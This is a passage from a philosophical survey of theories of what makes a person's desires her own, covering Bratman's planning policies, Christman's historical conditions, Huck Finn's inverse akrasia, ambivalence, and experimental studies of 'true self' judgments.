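According to the Notre Dame notes, Velleman also seems to conflate a desire to act for reasons with a desire to act for the best reasons. An agent must have the desire to act for some reason or other, but the woman has reasons both to watch the next video and to sleep, so this desire wouldn't settle which she does. A desire to act for the best reasons would settle it, but people can lose that desire and remain agents. Her brother, who happily stays up although he thinks bed would be better, seems to have lost it, at least in the evenings.

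*Agency and Alienation* rejects Velleman's search altogether. It argues that the agent is the whole human being and that no state inside her could play her role. It points out that a woman who puts on her coat, leaves the office and buys an evening newspaper hardly deliberates and expresses no deep values, yet nothing is defective about what she does. Velleman's theory seems designed for struggles and moments of reflection, but much of life involves neither.

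### Deciding what to count

Bratman's approach gives more definite answers about what a person values. In *Identification, Decision, and Treating as a Reason* (1996), he proposed that someone identifies with a desire when she decides to treat it as giving her a reason in her deliberation and planning, and does treat it that way.

Treating a desire as a reason differs from having the desire and from giving in to it. Suppose the woman is deciding over supper whether to charge her phone in the kitchen. If she treats her desire for videos as a reason, she will count the lost hour of fun against leaving the phone there. If she doesn't, she will give the fun no weight, but she will still take the craving into account as an obstacle, and may choose the kitchen because of it.

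A single decision can be short-lived, so Bratman came to rely on something more lasting. In *Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency*, Bratman (2000) said that human agents reflect on their motives, form plans, and see themselves as persisting through time, and that a theory of action should explain how these features are connected. He developed his answer in the essays collected in *Structures of Agency* (2007).

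Millgram (2013) explains Bratman's terms in *Segmented Agency*. A plan is a stable guide to conduct that a person needs some special reason to reconsider once she adopts it. A policy is an open-ended plan for cases of a certain type. A self-governing policy is about one's own plans and motives, particularly how much weight to give them. Millgram's example is a hiring committee that decides to give a lot of weight to an applicant's field, use affirmative action only to break ties, and ignore academic rank. On Bratman's account, a person values something if she wants it and has a policy of treating her desire for it as a justifying consideration.

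### Why a policy should have authority

Bratman agreed with Watson that second-order volitions only add to the competing desires, but he thought policies were different because of what they do over time. He relied on a theory of personal identity derived from John Locke, on which psychological ties make someone the same person over time. Locke had memory in mind, but intentions also provide such ties. If the woman decides on Sunday to see a dentist on Thursday, her intention is about what she will do on Thursday, and when she goes, she understands herself to be carrying it out. According to a review of his book *Structures of Agency* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Bratman thought beliefs and desires could also persist, but that connecting one time with another in this way isn't part of their function.

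Policies about reasons connect a person's plans more widely, because they influence one decision after another. Bratman concluded that because these policies help make her the same person over time, she is guiding herself when they guide her. He could therefore explain their authority without treating higher-order attitudes as special in themselves.

Bratman also answered the regress problem by arguing that a policy can apply to itself, as when a department decides by consensus that it will decide things by consensus. The policy must also not conflict with the person's other self-governing policies, which is Bratman's version of satisfaction. The depressed widower seemed to meet Frankfurt's version, but on Bratman's account he must also have a policy of treating his wish to be alone as a reason. If he has merely stopped going out, he has no such policy. If depression has led him to adopt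 one, nothing in the account excludes him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups Bratman's theory with Frankfurt's and Watson's as theories on which it doesn't matter how a person came by the attitudes that represent her.

Critics have attacked the inference from an attitude's ties over time to its authority. Franklin argued that an unwilling addict's craving for cocaine also creates such ties, although the addict is alienated from it. Bratman could say that a craving, unlike an intention, doesn't refer to the person's earlier or later intentions. But Hinchman (2017), in *What on Earth Was I Thinking*, describes an unwilling addict who also plans, and whose intentions are stable even though the resulting actions aren't fully attributable to him. Such an addict might set money aside every payday and keep every appointment with his dealer.

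Bratman's best reply is probably that this addict plans around his craving, as someone might plan around a bad back, without treating it as something that justifies taking the drug. This seems right, but it weakens the argument. The addict's plans connect his past and future as firmly as anyone's do, so ties over time can't be enough to give an attitude authority. It also matters that the attitude is about what to count as a reason, and Bratman still has to explain why that should make it the person's own.

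The review of *Structures of Agency* raises a different problem, about how policies work when people aren't thinking about themselves. Bratman held that a policy of not treating one's desire for revenge as a reason also rules out the simpler thought that revenge would justify doing something. The reviewer doubted this, because that thought is about revenge and not about anyone's desires. Similarly, the late-night viewer might faithfully follow her policy of never counting her craving as a reason, and still think that the next video, which is about octopuses, looks interesting.

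### Saturdays, Mondays and Ulysses

Bratman's theory bears more directly on unity than on the other three tests for a criterion of real values. The purpose of plans is to make a person's activities fit together, so we should expect her policies to be more consistent than her reactions.

Policies may also remove conflicts that were only apparent. The woman who approves of her late nights on Saturdays and condemns them on Mondays might have a single policy of counting the pleasure of the videos when she can sleep late and ignoring it when she has work. Her judgments would then be consistent. But this helps only if she really has such a policy, and a sympathetic friend could invent one to fit almost any pattern of behaviour.

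Later, in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, Bratman (2017) considered what is wrong with someone who keeps changing her mind. He used Sartre's young man, who decides to stay with his mother and then reconsiders and leaves to fight. Each time he acts on something he values, so he governs himself. But his second choice breaks with his earlier plan, and Bratman concluded that he governs himself less fully over time than if he had kept to it. His choices may still be unified at a higher level, for example if he always intended to give loyalty its due.

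Bratman distinguished governing oneself over time from merely managing oneself. Ulysses, who has himself tied to the mast so that he can't follow the sirens, manages himself successfully but doesn't govern himself while they sing. Similarly, if the woman asks her sister to take the phone away at midnight, she may get her sleep by managing herself without governing herself.

To explain why continuity matters, Bratman compared a person at different times to people acting together. Two people who paint a house together each count on the other's intention and fit their own work around it. Similarly, the woman who chooses a bedtime on Sunday counts on her intention on Monday night, and on Monday she can continue with that plan. Bratman acknowledged that the parallel is only partial, since Monday's choices can't influence Sunday's. The comparison shows what is attractive about keeping to a plan,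 but people also have good reasons to leave some joint projects.

### Policies people outgrow

Suppose that at thirty a surgeon adopted a policy of never treating her own tiredness as a reason to turn down work. It has shaped her career, her marriage and her holidays. At fifty-five she no longer sees the sense in it, though it still guides her reasoning. On Bratman's account the policy has a strong claim to represent her, because it has connected so much of her life. Yet she would probably say that it no longer does.

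Bratman can say that she is no longer satisfied with the policy if it conflicts with a newer one, such as a policy of protecting her health. But she may not have formed a newer one yet. Franklin described a similar case, in which Kevin is in conflict about how to spend his summer. In a moment of awakening, Kevin judges it best to devote the summer to his family, and he decides to do so. Franklin thought the decision was Kevin's own even though no policy he was already satisfied with supported it. Bratman could add that Kevin identified with his desire in making the decision, but this would not help, because Bratman's theory explains the decision by something Kevin had already identified with.

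Millgram thinks the difficulty is general. People learn new occupations and standards, so their lives normally come in segments. If someone's ideas about what counts as a reason were fundamentally wrong, she could not correct them by relying on them to decide. He concludes that theories that treat a unified agent as the ideal leave out much of how people change.

Millgram also doubted that every policy a person follows is really hers. Policies are useful largely because judgments of value leave many choices open. The woman's reasons favour an early night but don't determine whether she should stop at eleven or half past eleven, so she picks a rule because she needs one. Millgram compared such rules to a department's resolution to ignore candidates' strengths in history, which the members follow without believing that those strengths are irrelevant. The worry is fair for rules she would gladly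 swap for others, but less serious when she also cares about what the rule protects.

### People with few policies

A fisherman lives day to day and has never formed a view about what to count as a reason. He drops whatever he is doing when his daughter rings, and he would be miserable away from the sea. He clearly values his daughter and the sea, but it isn't obvious that he has a policy about either.

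Bratman allowed for what he called quasi-policies, such as an ideal of citizenship, which guide the weight people give to things without being intentions. The fisherman might have an ideal of fatherhood without realising it. One could also say that he has a policy he has never put into words. But if regular behaviour were enough to show this, the woman's forty videos a night would show that she has a policy of watching them. Bratman needs further evidence that a person treats a desire as a reason, and there may be little of it for people who rarely plan. He offered his theory as a model of one way people govern themselves, and left open that there may be others.

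Bratman's account does better with people who value things more than they judge them to be worth. A parent may believe that two other children's welfare matters more than her own child's, and still give her own child's welfare more weight. On Bratman's account, she values her child's welfare more because her policy is to give it more weight. The reviewer asked why this policy isn't irrational, given what she believes. Bratman's definition doesn't answer that question, but it gives the right result if the aim is only to find out what she values.

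### Korsgaard's practical identities

In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Christine Korsgaard gave a different account of the standard people use when they reflect. She argued that because people can step back from their impulses, they have to decide whether to treat them as reasons. An impulse becomes a reason if it survives this scrutiny, which she called reflective endorsement. The standard comes from a person's practical identity, a description under which she values herself, such as being someone's mother or a member of a profession. If she acted against it badly enough, she would no longer be that person in her own eyes. This standard has more content than Velleman's desire to act in accordance with reasons, and it covers the fisherman, who values himself as a father whether or not he plans. But people have several identities, and some of them are bad. Korsgaard thought they all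 depend on valuing oneself simply as a human being, and that this commits everyone to morality. Ally, discussing her related view that people constitute themselves as agents by acting on the moral law, argues that such a law doesn't follow logically from the freedom people must assume when they deliberate.

### What each account says about the videos

| | What decides the matter | The woman who wishes she could stop | Her brother, who thinks bed would be better but loves his late nights |
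|---|---|---|---|
| Velleman | Which motives the desire to act in accordance with reasons supports | Sleep, if she thinks the reasons favour it | Apparently sleep, since he thinks the better reasons favour it |
| Bratman | Which desires the person has a policy of counting as reasons | Sleep, if her wish is part of a settled policy | Late nights, if he has a policy of counting them |
| Korsgaard | Which desires fit an identity under which the person values himself or herself | Sleep, if she values herself as a dependable colleague | Depends on how he sees himself |

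Frankfurt and Watson would also say that the woman really values sleep, so her example doesn't help much in choosing between the theories, but her brother's does. Velleman seems committed to saying that the motive that plays the role of the brother himself loses every night, yet the brother isn't struggling and doesn't feel beaten. Bratman's verdict fits him better. To be confident of it, we would need to see the late nights influence his choices when he isn't holding the phone. For example, he might turn down a better-paid job because it starts at six, and give the late nights as his reason.

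## Cases where endorsement and ownership come apart, 1986–2026

A man may love his late nights although he thinks an early bedtime would be better, so it seems that something can be a person's own without being what he judges best. A person may also approve of an attitude that other people instilled in her, so her approval doesn't seem to be enough to make the attitude her own. And some people approve of two ways of life that they can't combine. Philosophers have used such cases against theories of endorsement since the 1980s, and defenders have responded by adding or dropping conditions or by accepting the awkward result.

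### Approval that other people produced

A woman grew up in a town where every girl learned that a good wife doesn't drive. She is now forty, and her husband takes her wherever she needs to go. She has thought about this arrangement, approves of it and has no wish to want anything else. Frankfurt and Watson would both have to count the preference as hers, but many people would hesitate because the town that taught her the preference also taught her to approve of it. The preference alone is ordinary, since plenty of people who could drive would rather not.

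A similar doubt can arise when nobody has taught her anything. Suppose the family had only one car, her husband needed it for work, and after ten years she concluded that driving is stressful and that she had never wanted to do it. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster discussed people who stop wanting what they can't get, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster distinguished them from people who deliberately train themselves to want less.

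Examining a person's present attitudes may not reveal that they are the product of conditioning. Marilyn Friedman suggested in 1986 that a person becomes autonomous by integrating her desires, her intermediate standards and her highest principles, without giving any level special status. John Christman objected in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) that conditioning could produce a perfectly integrated set of attitudes. Requiring that her whole life fit together doesn't solve this, because someone whose teachers conditioned her thoroughly enough may follow their directives until she dies.

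Christman therefore asked how a desire developed. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, sets out his conditions before criticising them. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if:

1. she did not resist its development when she attended to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended;
2. her lack of resistance did not result from anything that inhibits self-reflection;
3. her reflection is minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

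By minimal rationality Christman meant roughly that her beliefs don't plainly contradict one another and that her preferences don't run in a circle.

Suppose the woman learns how she came to dislike the idea of driving, including the jokes her aunts made and the instructor who wouldn't take girls. Her preference fails the first condition if she would have resisted these influences had she noticed them at the time. Indifference on her part would count for little if her parents punished her for asking questions, because they may have left her unable to consider the matter. In the version with one car, her preference may fail the third condition if she told herself that driving was stressful in order to stop minding.

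Christman's account was similar to Dworkin's requirement of procedural independence, but Christman dropped the idea that a person must identify with the desire. This let him avoid asking whether she also identifies with her identification.

Mele pointed out that Christman required rationality only in reflection on how a desire developed. The late-night viewer may have first noticed her growing taste for videos on holiday, when she was clear-headed and amused by it. She would then satisfy all three conditions for a craving she now wants to be rid of. According to Mele, Christman told him in correspondence that he wanted to require rationality in the present too. In *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993), Christman also extended his conditions from desires to values and character traits. His later theory, which Quante (2012) examines in *Assessing “non-alienation” in John Christman’s conception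 of personal autonomy*, includes a condition of non-alienation. That would presumably exclude a craving the viewer now finds foreign to her.

### Causes nobody chose

Adding conditions about the past raises a harder problem, because every attitude has causes the person didn't choose. Christman conceded at the outset that nobody is self-made. Some philosophers conclude that brainwashing is only a vivid example of what is true of everyone. On this view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls incompatibilist, a person doesn't govern herself if events beyond her control determine her motives.

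Christman's second condition has to separate harmful causes from harmless ones. Parents who encourage a girl to question everything shape the way she reflects, and so do parents who punish her questions. The first pair seem to have developed her ability to reflect and the second to have damaged it, but that judgment relies on an idea of good reflection that a description of her history doesn't supply.

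Some philosophers hold that an influence undermines self-government when it leaves a person insensitive to the reasons she has. Others, who defend "relational" accounts, hold that other people can prevent someone from forming her own point of view by destroying the self-respect or self-trust she needs for it. If a woman believes she is too silly to learn to drive, a relational account explains what has gone wrong better than a history of her preferences does. But both proposals give up the neutrality that made endorsement attractive. The person no longer has the last word on which attitudes are hers, because someone else may judge her reasons or her self-respect better than she does.

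Christman argued against taking that step. He wrote in a note that for any process a critic names as a threat to autonomy, one can imagine a person who autonomously wants that process to form her choices. A man might enter a monastery so that its discipline will change what he wants. If it does, his new wants are arguably his own because he asked for them. The same discipline imposed on a six-year-old boy seems different, and the natural explanation is that he never agreed to it. But people acquire their first values before they have any settled outlook from which to agree to them, so consent can explain why later changes are their own but not why their first values are.

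Defenders of endorsement can also accept the result. Frankfurt set no conditions on where volitions come from, so he can say that the woman's preference is her own if she is satisfied with it. Nomy Arpaly's *Unprincipled Virtue* offers some support for this. As a Metapsychology review of the book explains, people often acquire beliefs in childhood, or decide how to vote, with little reason or self-control, and we still hold them responsible. Arpaly suspected that her critics wanted to minimise the role of luck in making people who they are.

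This is persuasive about responsibility, but a friend of the woman who doesn't drive is asking what she values and how to treat her. The woman does value the arrangement, in that she would defend it and be upset to lose it. Her history is mainly evidence about how likely she is to keep valuing it if her circumstances changed. It gives her friend a good reason to offer her a driving lesson, but no reason to overrule her if she declines. A friend who argues with her also influences what she endorses, as would an AI system that helps people reflect.

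### Huckleberry Finn

In Mark Twain's novel *The Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* (1884), a boy named Huck travels down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Like everyone around him, Huck believes that helping Jim means stealing from Jim's owner, a woman who never did Huck any harm. He sets off in a canoe to report Jim, but when he meets two men looking for runaways, he lets them think that the man on the raft is his father and has smallpox. He goes back ashamed that he was too weak to do what he thinks is right.

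In 1974, Jonathan Bennett discussed Huck Finn's failure to turn Jim in as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality. Arpaly and Schroeder (1999) called cases like this "inverse akrasia" in *Praise, blame and the whole self*. Akrasia is acting against one's own judgment, usually for the worse, but Huck does so for the better. They argued that such people deserve praise, and that theories which locate the real self in reflective reason or higher-order volitions can't explain why, since Huck, on reflection, thought he should turn Jim in.

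In "Praise, Blame and the Whole Self" (1999), Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder proposed that praise and blame depend on a person's whole self. An action deserves more of either when the beliefs and desires behind it are better integrated into the agent's personality, meaning that they are deep and don't conflict with other deep ones. Huck Finn protects Jim, who has escaped slavery, even though he believes he should turn him in. He would deserve less credit if he had protected Jim only because he was in a good mood. But he acts out of a friendship that has grown over weeks on the river and affects much of what he does. On this view, he can deserve credit for acting on that friendship even if he doesn't approve of doing so.

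One difficulty is that Huck's belief about slavery is also deep. He has held it all his life, and it conflicts with his friendship. So the friendship is less integrated than it would be in a boy raised among abolitionists, and Huck should deserve less credit than that boy for the same act, though many readers would say he deserves more. A second difficulty is Christman's objection to Friedman, which applies here too, because conditioning could produce a person's whole personality and not just the part that reflects.

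Huck is also a weaker counterexample to Frankfurt than to Watson. Later in the novel he writes a letter telling Jim's owner where Jim is, remembers Jim's kindness, and tears the letter up, accepting that he will go to hell for it. He still believes that helping Jim is wrong, so it isn't what he judges best. But Frankfurt never required a second-order volition to express a moral view, so he could say that Huck now wants his loyalty to win, and that helping Jim is therefore Huck's own act. This reply doesn't work for the canoe episode, when Huck sets out to follow his conscience and regrets failing to.

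Clarke argues in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience* (2020) that a careful reading of the novel, especially its final part, doesn't support the lessons that Bennett and Arpaly drew from it. In that part, Huck goes along with Tom Sawyer's needlessly elaborate plan to rescue Jim, which prolongs Jim's captivity. Philosophers can reply that the example works with any boy like the one Bennett described, whether or not Twain's Huck is one. But the example persuades partly because readers have long been fond of Huck. People may also be quicker to see someone's real self in his good impulses than in his bad ones, and psychologists have tested whether they are.

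### Asking for less endorsement

Some philosophers think an endorsement theory can handle such cases if it requires less endorsement. In *The Minimal Approval Account of Attributability*, Gorman describes a murderer choosing between a killing spree, which he regards as a hobby, and his morning session at the gym. He chooses the gym, which fits his values and plans, but then gives in to the wish to kill. Because he acts against his second-order volition, Frankfurt's account implies that the killing isn't his own, which is clearly wrong.

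Gorman concludes that a person needs to endorse her motive only in part, and only hypothetically, for it to be her own. Theresa, for example, is at work and wants to finish an assignment, write some thank-you emails, and slap her boss. She gives most weight to the assignment, some to the emails, and none to the slap, an urge that pops into her head now and then. If she writes the emails, she has acted on something she wanted for herself, though not on what she wanted most. If she slaps her boss, the motive is wholly alien to her. Gorman adds that the person must approve of satisfying the desire. Someone who gives in to an urge only to make it stop, as a person with Tourette syndrome might, doesn't meet this condition.

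The account also fits Huck, if he would on reflection give even a little weight to his loyalty. It handles the late-night viewer better than Frankfurt's 1971 theory did. She sees some value in another video, so her staying up is attributable to her, and her colleague can fairly complain about the missed shift. But because the account requires so little, it is a poor guide to what she values. Nearly everything she does would meet its standard, including the things she most regrets, and we would still need to know how much weight she gives to each.

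### Caring about something without approving of it

Another reply is to drop endorsement and identify a person's own attitudes by what she cares about. Frankfurt himself later wrote more about caring than about second-order volitions. Agnieszka Jaworska went further and argued that people can care without reflecting on their attitudes at all.

Jaworska's examples include people with Alzheimer's disease. Suppose a retired translator once signed a directive refusing antibiotics if she ever became unable to read. She now has Alzheimer's and can't follow a page, but she looks after the seedlings at her care home. She worries about frost, is delighted when the seedlings come up, and is ashamed if she forgets to water them. By the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's argument, her earlier wishes should prevail because she no longer has a view of her life as a whole. Jaworska replied in 1999 that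 people can value things without such a view. It is enough that the translator would think it a mistake to stop wanting the seedlings to thrive, and that her self-esteem depends partly on how well she looks after them.

In 2007 Jaworska argued that caring is a pattern of emotions, such as fear when what we care about is in danger, relief when it is safe and grief when it is lost. These emotions connect a person's life over time, somewhat as Bratman thought policies do, so they can represent her standpoint. Young children can care in this way long before they have opinions about their own desires. The translator may be a wanton by Frankfurt's definition, but it seems wrong to say that nothing matters to her beyond her strongest impulse. Jaworska's argument doesn't settle whether the translator's doctor should give her antibiotics, but it does give him a reason to consider what she cares about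 now, along with her earlier values and her comfort.

Sripada built a theory of the self on a similar idea. On his view, a person's self is the set of her cares, and an action expresses her self when those cares motivate it. Huck cares about Jim, so his lie to the two men expresses his self, whatever he believes about slavery.

A woman who has divorced a man who lied to her for years may still worry when he is ill and wish she didn't. By Jaworska's test, she cares about him. By Sripada's, the answer is less clear, because one of his marks of caring is wanting to go on caring, and she doesn't want to. That mark is itself a second-order desire, so a theory meant to replace endorsement still partly relies on it. This may be a strength, because although the worry is plainly hers, someone choosing a present for her would be wrong to treat it as one of her values.

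Theories based on cares also have trouble with people who follow their judgment. *Inverse enkrasia and the real self* calls the older theories "reflectivist" and objects to the newer ones that replaced them. Enkrasia is acting as one judges best. Suppose Huck had done so by turning Jim in, with great effort and against all his affection. If his affection is his real self and the town gave him his conscience, the betrayal wouldn't be his. But he would have thought about it, decided on it and struggled to do it, and we would blame him.

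### Agamemnon and the Rat Man

People can also endorse two things that conflict. Frankfurt distinguished conflicts that a person can resolve by doing one thing and then the other, such as wanting to see a film and to play football, from conflicts in which she is pulled in opposite directions about the same thing. In the second case, he thought, she doesn't know what she really wants and can't pursue her goals effectively. His remedy was to side wholeheartedly with one desire against the other.

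In his Tanner Lectures, which Golden discusses in *Taking Our Selves Too Seriously*, Frankfurt also presented wholeheartedness as good in itself. He argued that reflecting on our motives divides us, and that accepting the motives that move us restores our unity. Golden objects that this makes every inner conflict look like a defect, when people often learn and change through such conflicts.

Velleman's *Identification and Identity* (2001, reprinted in *Self to Self*, 2020) traces how Frankfurt came to think, in his later work, that some cares make a person who she is. She can't help endorsing these cares, and she can't bring herself to act against them. Frankfurt's example was Agamemnon, who had to choose between his daughter and his army. Frankfurt thought that the choice destroyed Agamemnon, and that in a sense the person he had been no longer existed. This offers an answer to the authority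 problem, because it implies that people have to obey such cares to survive as themselves.

Velleman replied that Agamemnon's story does have a sequel, in which he comes home and his wife murders him. The legend would lose much of its power if she killed a different man from the one who left. People who betray a commitment or fall out of love with a husband are changed, but they are still the same people, which is why they can feel guilty. Velleman thought that we accept Frankfurt's picture because we find it comforting to believe that our love for someone belongs to our essence, so that our anger can't destroy it.

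Velleman discussed a patient of Freud's known as the Rat Man, who loved his father desperately and also hated him, and who kept doing things and then undoing them. Velleman argued that the man became ill because of how he dealt with his ambivalence, not because of the ambivalence itself. The man insisted that his hostile thoughts were foreign to him, and because he kept his hatred apart from his love, neither could soften the other. Velleman acknowledged that Frankfurt recommends consciously rejecting a feeling, not hiding it from oneself. But he doubted that conscious rejection would have been much healthier, and thought the man should have accepted that he was ambivalent towards his father.

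But disowning a desire sometimes works. Elsewhere in *Self to Self*, Velleman describes a colleague who gave up smoking by not thinking of himself as a smoker. He pretended that he had no craving, so he treated withdrawal symptoms as odd irritations to ignore. Over time the craving went away. One difference between the two men may be that a son's hatred of his father is usually about something the father did, so a son who disowns it loses sight of a grievance, whereas a craving for nicotine is not about anything. If so, whether a person can safely disown a feeling depends on whether it is a mere push or resembles an opinion, which is the question Scanlon asked about desires.

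*Backsliding and Bad Faith* compares people who say a lapse wasn't really them because they are trying to change with people who say it because they are in denial. What they do next is better evidence of their reason than how sincere they sound.

### Living with both

Ambivalence may be the honest response to some conflicts between values. Gunnarsson's *In Defense of Ambivalence and Alienation* (2014) develops the story of Donnie Brasco, an FBI agent who infiltrates the Mafia and comes to value his life there. He wants both lives, though each promotes what the other undermines. He can't conclude that one is better or that they are equally good. Gunnarsson distinguishes five ways Brasco could respond.

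| Response | What Brasco does | Is he wholehearted? |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection | Chooses one life, and the attractions of the other no longer count for him | Yes |
| Transformation | Finds a compromise, such as an exciting job mostly on the side of the law | Yes |
| Residual ambivalence | Chooses one life or a compromise, but feels what he has given up as a loss | No |
| Division | Leads both lives and stops comparing them | Yes, within each |
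| Radical ambivalence | Leads both lives and keeps trying, without success, to decide between them | No |

Most critics of Frankfurt defend only residual ambivalence, which is easy to accept. People who choose a career or a country often still regret giving up the alternative, and this doesn't show that they chose badly. Lippitt (2015) argues in *Forgiveness and the Rat Man* that an important variety of forgiveness also contains an ambivalence that wholeheartedness can't easily accommodate. A man may sincerely forgive his sister for selling their mother's ring and still be angry. If he weren't angry, he might value the ring less or take the wrong less seriously.

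Gunnarsson also defends radical ambivalence, and argues that it is sometimes the only way to be true to oneself. He imagines Brasco as a policeman in Berlin during the week and a criminal in New York at weekends, so that his actions in one city don't defeat those in the other. He leaves aside whether this would be moral or good for Brasco. Choosing a side would probably misrepresent such a man. But his victims have good reason to want him to choose, and anyone acting on his behalf would not know what to do.

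Chen (2024), in *Frankfurt's concept of identification*, proposes that Frankfurt should have kept identification and dropped the requirement of wholeheartedness. Weak identification only requires forming a second-order volition in favour of a desire, while strong identification also requires the absence of conflict. Chen compares two dieters who both judge it better not to drink cola and refuse it. One is content, while the other loves cola and is torn. Frankfurt's theory implies that the torn man's judgment isn't fully his own and that he doesn't refuse freely. Chen finds this implausible, since the torn man's effort is good evidence of where he stands.

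Chen also borrows a case from Robert Kane. A businesswoman on her way to an important meeting sees someone in trouble in an alley. She identifies both with her ambition and with her wish to help, and they are about equally strong. If she stops to help, she acts freely and for a purpose, although she never became wholehearted. On Chen's view, being wholehearted may make a person more free or more responsible, but a person can own what she does without it.

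This seems right about the businesswoman, and also explains why the losing desire is still the person's own after a decision. If the contented dieter gives in one evening without a second thought, his long-standing judgment about cola is still his. But weak identification often doesn't settle what a person wants overall. Chen also accepts that it doesn't solve the authority problem by itself, and suggests following Stump in requiring that second-order volitions come from reasoning about what is good.

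### Which tests endorsement fails

Endorsement fails the test against cases in the example of the woman who doesn't drive, because it includes an attitude that many people think it should exclude. Christman's repair brings back a version of the regress problem, because the woman's judgment about how her preference developed also has a history, and there is no obvious place to stop asking about such histories.

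Endorsement fails in the opposite way for Huck and the translator, because it excludes attitudes that seem to be their own. Their cases also make the authority problem worse. It is hard to see why Huck's conscience should determine his real values simply because it consists of judgments about his affection for Jim, when he absorbed those judgments from his town and developed the affection himself.

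In Brasco's case, endorsement fails the test of unity because his considered attitudes are as divided as his impulses. Becoming wholehearted by disowning one side would restore unity, but if Velleman is right, people may do this out of fear, and then their endorsements are consistent only because they leave out the side they disowned.

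## Experiments on the true self and on whether endorsed preferences hold together, 1999–2026

Philosophers who argue from cases rely on their readers' sense of which attitudes are a person's own. Many readers feel that Huck Finn's loyalty to Jim is more truly his than his conscience is, and that the unwilling addict's wish to stop is more truly his than his craving. Psychologists have found that these judgments depend considerably on what the reader thinks is good. Economists and computer scientists have compared what people do with what they say they want, and some of their results bear on whether endorsements are steadier or better organised than the reactions they would replace.

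### Changes for the better

Readers of *A Christmas Carol* tend to feel that the miser Scrooge has discovered his true nature when he becomes generous at the end. In *The True Self*, Strohminger, Knobe and Newman (2017) use him to illustrate an idea they think most people hold, that some of a person's characteristics are who she really is and the rest are superficial.

Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) asked 130 people to imagine a man who was unlike them in almost every way and who had changed. In some stories he changed for the better, as when a deadbeat father became a loving one. In others he changed for the worse, or in a way that hardly matters, such as switching to a different type of computer. Participants then said whether the change came from his true self (defined as the deepest and most essential aspect of his being), his "surface self" (what he had learned from society or other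 people), or neither. They attributed changes for the better to the true self much more often than changes for the worse.

Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated the study with 803 Americans, using preregistered methods and analyses. They found the same pattern, but about half as strong. The type of change accounted for 20% of the variation in answers that other factors didn't explain, compared with 39% in the original.

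Each participant read four stories of each type. On average, they attributed 2.72 of the good changes, 2.14 of the bad ones and 1.46 of the neutral ones to the true self. So people lean towards seeing the better person as the real one, but they also attributed more than half of the bad changes to the true self.

The results also varied by story. In one about alcoholism, 65% of the people who read about a change for the better credited the true self, compared with 35% of those who read about a change for the worse. In one about a boss, the pattern reversed, with 44% crediting the true self for a change for the better and 59% for a change for the worse. Perhaps people suspect that a boss who becomes worse has only stopped pretending. Whatever the reason, a general belief that people are good deep down can't explain every answer.

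### The judge's own values

The original researchers' second study, with 201 participants, used changes that liberals and conservatives were likely to judge differently. Four moved a person towards conservative values, as when an atheist became religious or a promiscuous person became monogamous. Four moved a person towards liberal values, as when someone stopped being sexist or began to support protecting the environment. Participants rated how far they agreed that something deep within the person had always been calling for the change, and that the true self had then emerged. Lee and Feldman's replication gave these average ratings on a nine-point scale:

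| Participants | Changes towards liberal values | Changes towards conservative values |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals (414) | 6.11 | 4.89 |
| Independents (160) | 5.75 | 5.64 |
| Conservatives (218) | 5.57 | 6.63 |

Liberals and conservatives each saw the true self in the changes they approved of, while the independents hardly distinguished between the two types. The interaction between politics and type of change accounted for 35% of the relevant variation, compared with 4% in 2014. It may have been larger in the replication because Americans had become more divided or because the new rating scale worked better. Lee and Feldman found small discrepancies when they recalculated some of this study's original figures, but they didn't think these affected its conclusions.

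The comparison is a little rough because almost anyone would approve of some of the "liberal" changes, such as from greed to generosity or from vandalising abortion clinics to leaving them alone. This probably explains why conservatives rated the liberal changes fairly highly, and it suggests that a cleaner set of stories would have shown a larger difference.

These stories describe people who changed, while most of the philosophers' cases concern someone in conflict. Newman and his colleagues also considered conflict. As Strohminger and colleagues report, liberals counted homosexual urges as part of a person's true self and conservatives did not. Suppose a Christian has these urges, believes that acting on them is a sin, and wants to resist them. Frankfurt and Watson would both say that the wish to resist is his own. If ordinary people judged by endorsement, liberals and conservatives would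 agree about him, since his beliefs are the same whoever is judging.

The judge's approval doesn't always determine what counts as the true self either. Participants also considered a man who morally endorses same-sex couples but feels repelled by them. Many said that both the principle and the repulsion belonged to his true self, and saw him as fundamentally divided.

Earlier studies had found that people's opinions about what someone values, whether he is happy and whether he has shown weakness of will vary with whether they approve of his behaviour. *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (2015) used the same materials in five experiments and traced these differences to a belief that everyone has a true self calling him to be virtuous. On this evidence, two honest observers with different morals could watch the same man and reach different conclusions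 about his values.

### Relying on intuitions about cases

A philosopher who uses a case as evidence could check for this effect by reversing which desire seems morally good. The unwilling addict wants to quit a drug that most readers think is ruining him. A reversed case would be a man raised to despise beggars who has an urge to give them money, hates the urge, and gives in to it every week. The structure is the same, but many readers will feel that the urge is the better part of him, and perhaps the real one. If so, their verdict on the addict depended partly on their opinion of drugs, and it supports Frankfurt less than it seemed to.

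The same check applies to cases that count against endorsement. The translator with Alzheimer's disease cares about her seedlings, and it seems wrong to deny that this concern is her own. Denying it might seem less wrong if the illness had made her spiteful and she cared just as consistently about upsetting the other residents. Strohminger and colleagues cite a study in which patients' relatives saw more change "deep down" with frontotemporal dementia, which mainly damages moral capacities, than with Alzheimer's, which mainly damages memory. If the translator had become spiteful, her relatives would probably say that this wasn't really her. Jaworska's theory gives no reason to treat the two patterns of caring differently.

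Few people have strong moral feelings about whether a dieter drinks cola or a man goes to bed at two, so judgments about these cases are less likely to reflect the judge's morals. But neutral stories also give people less basis for a judgment. Lee and Feldman's participants attributed only about a third of the neutral changes to the true self, and many seemed to think the true self had nothing to do with the changes.

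When outside judges review a person's record and say which of her preferences are the real ones, their answers will partly reflect their own values. Adding judges would reduce random errors but not a shared bias, and a panel made up mostly of liberals or mostly of conservatives would lean in a predictable direction.

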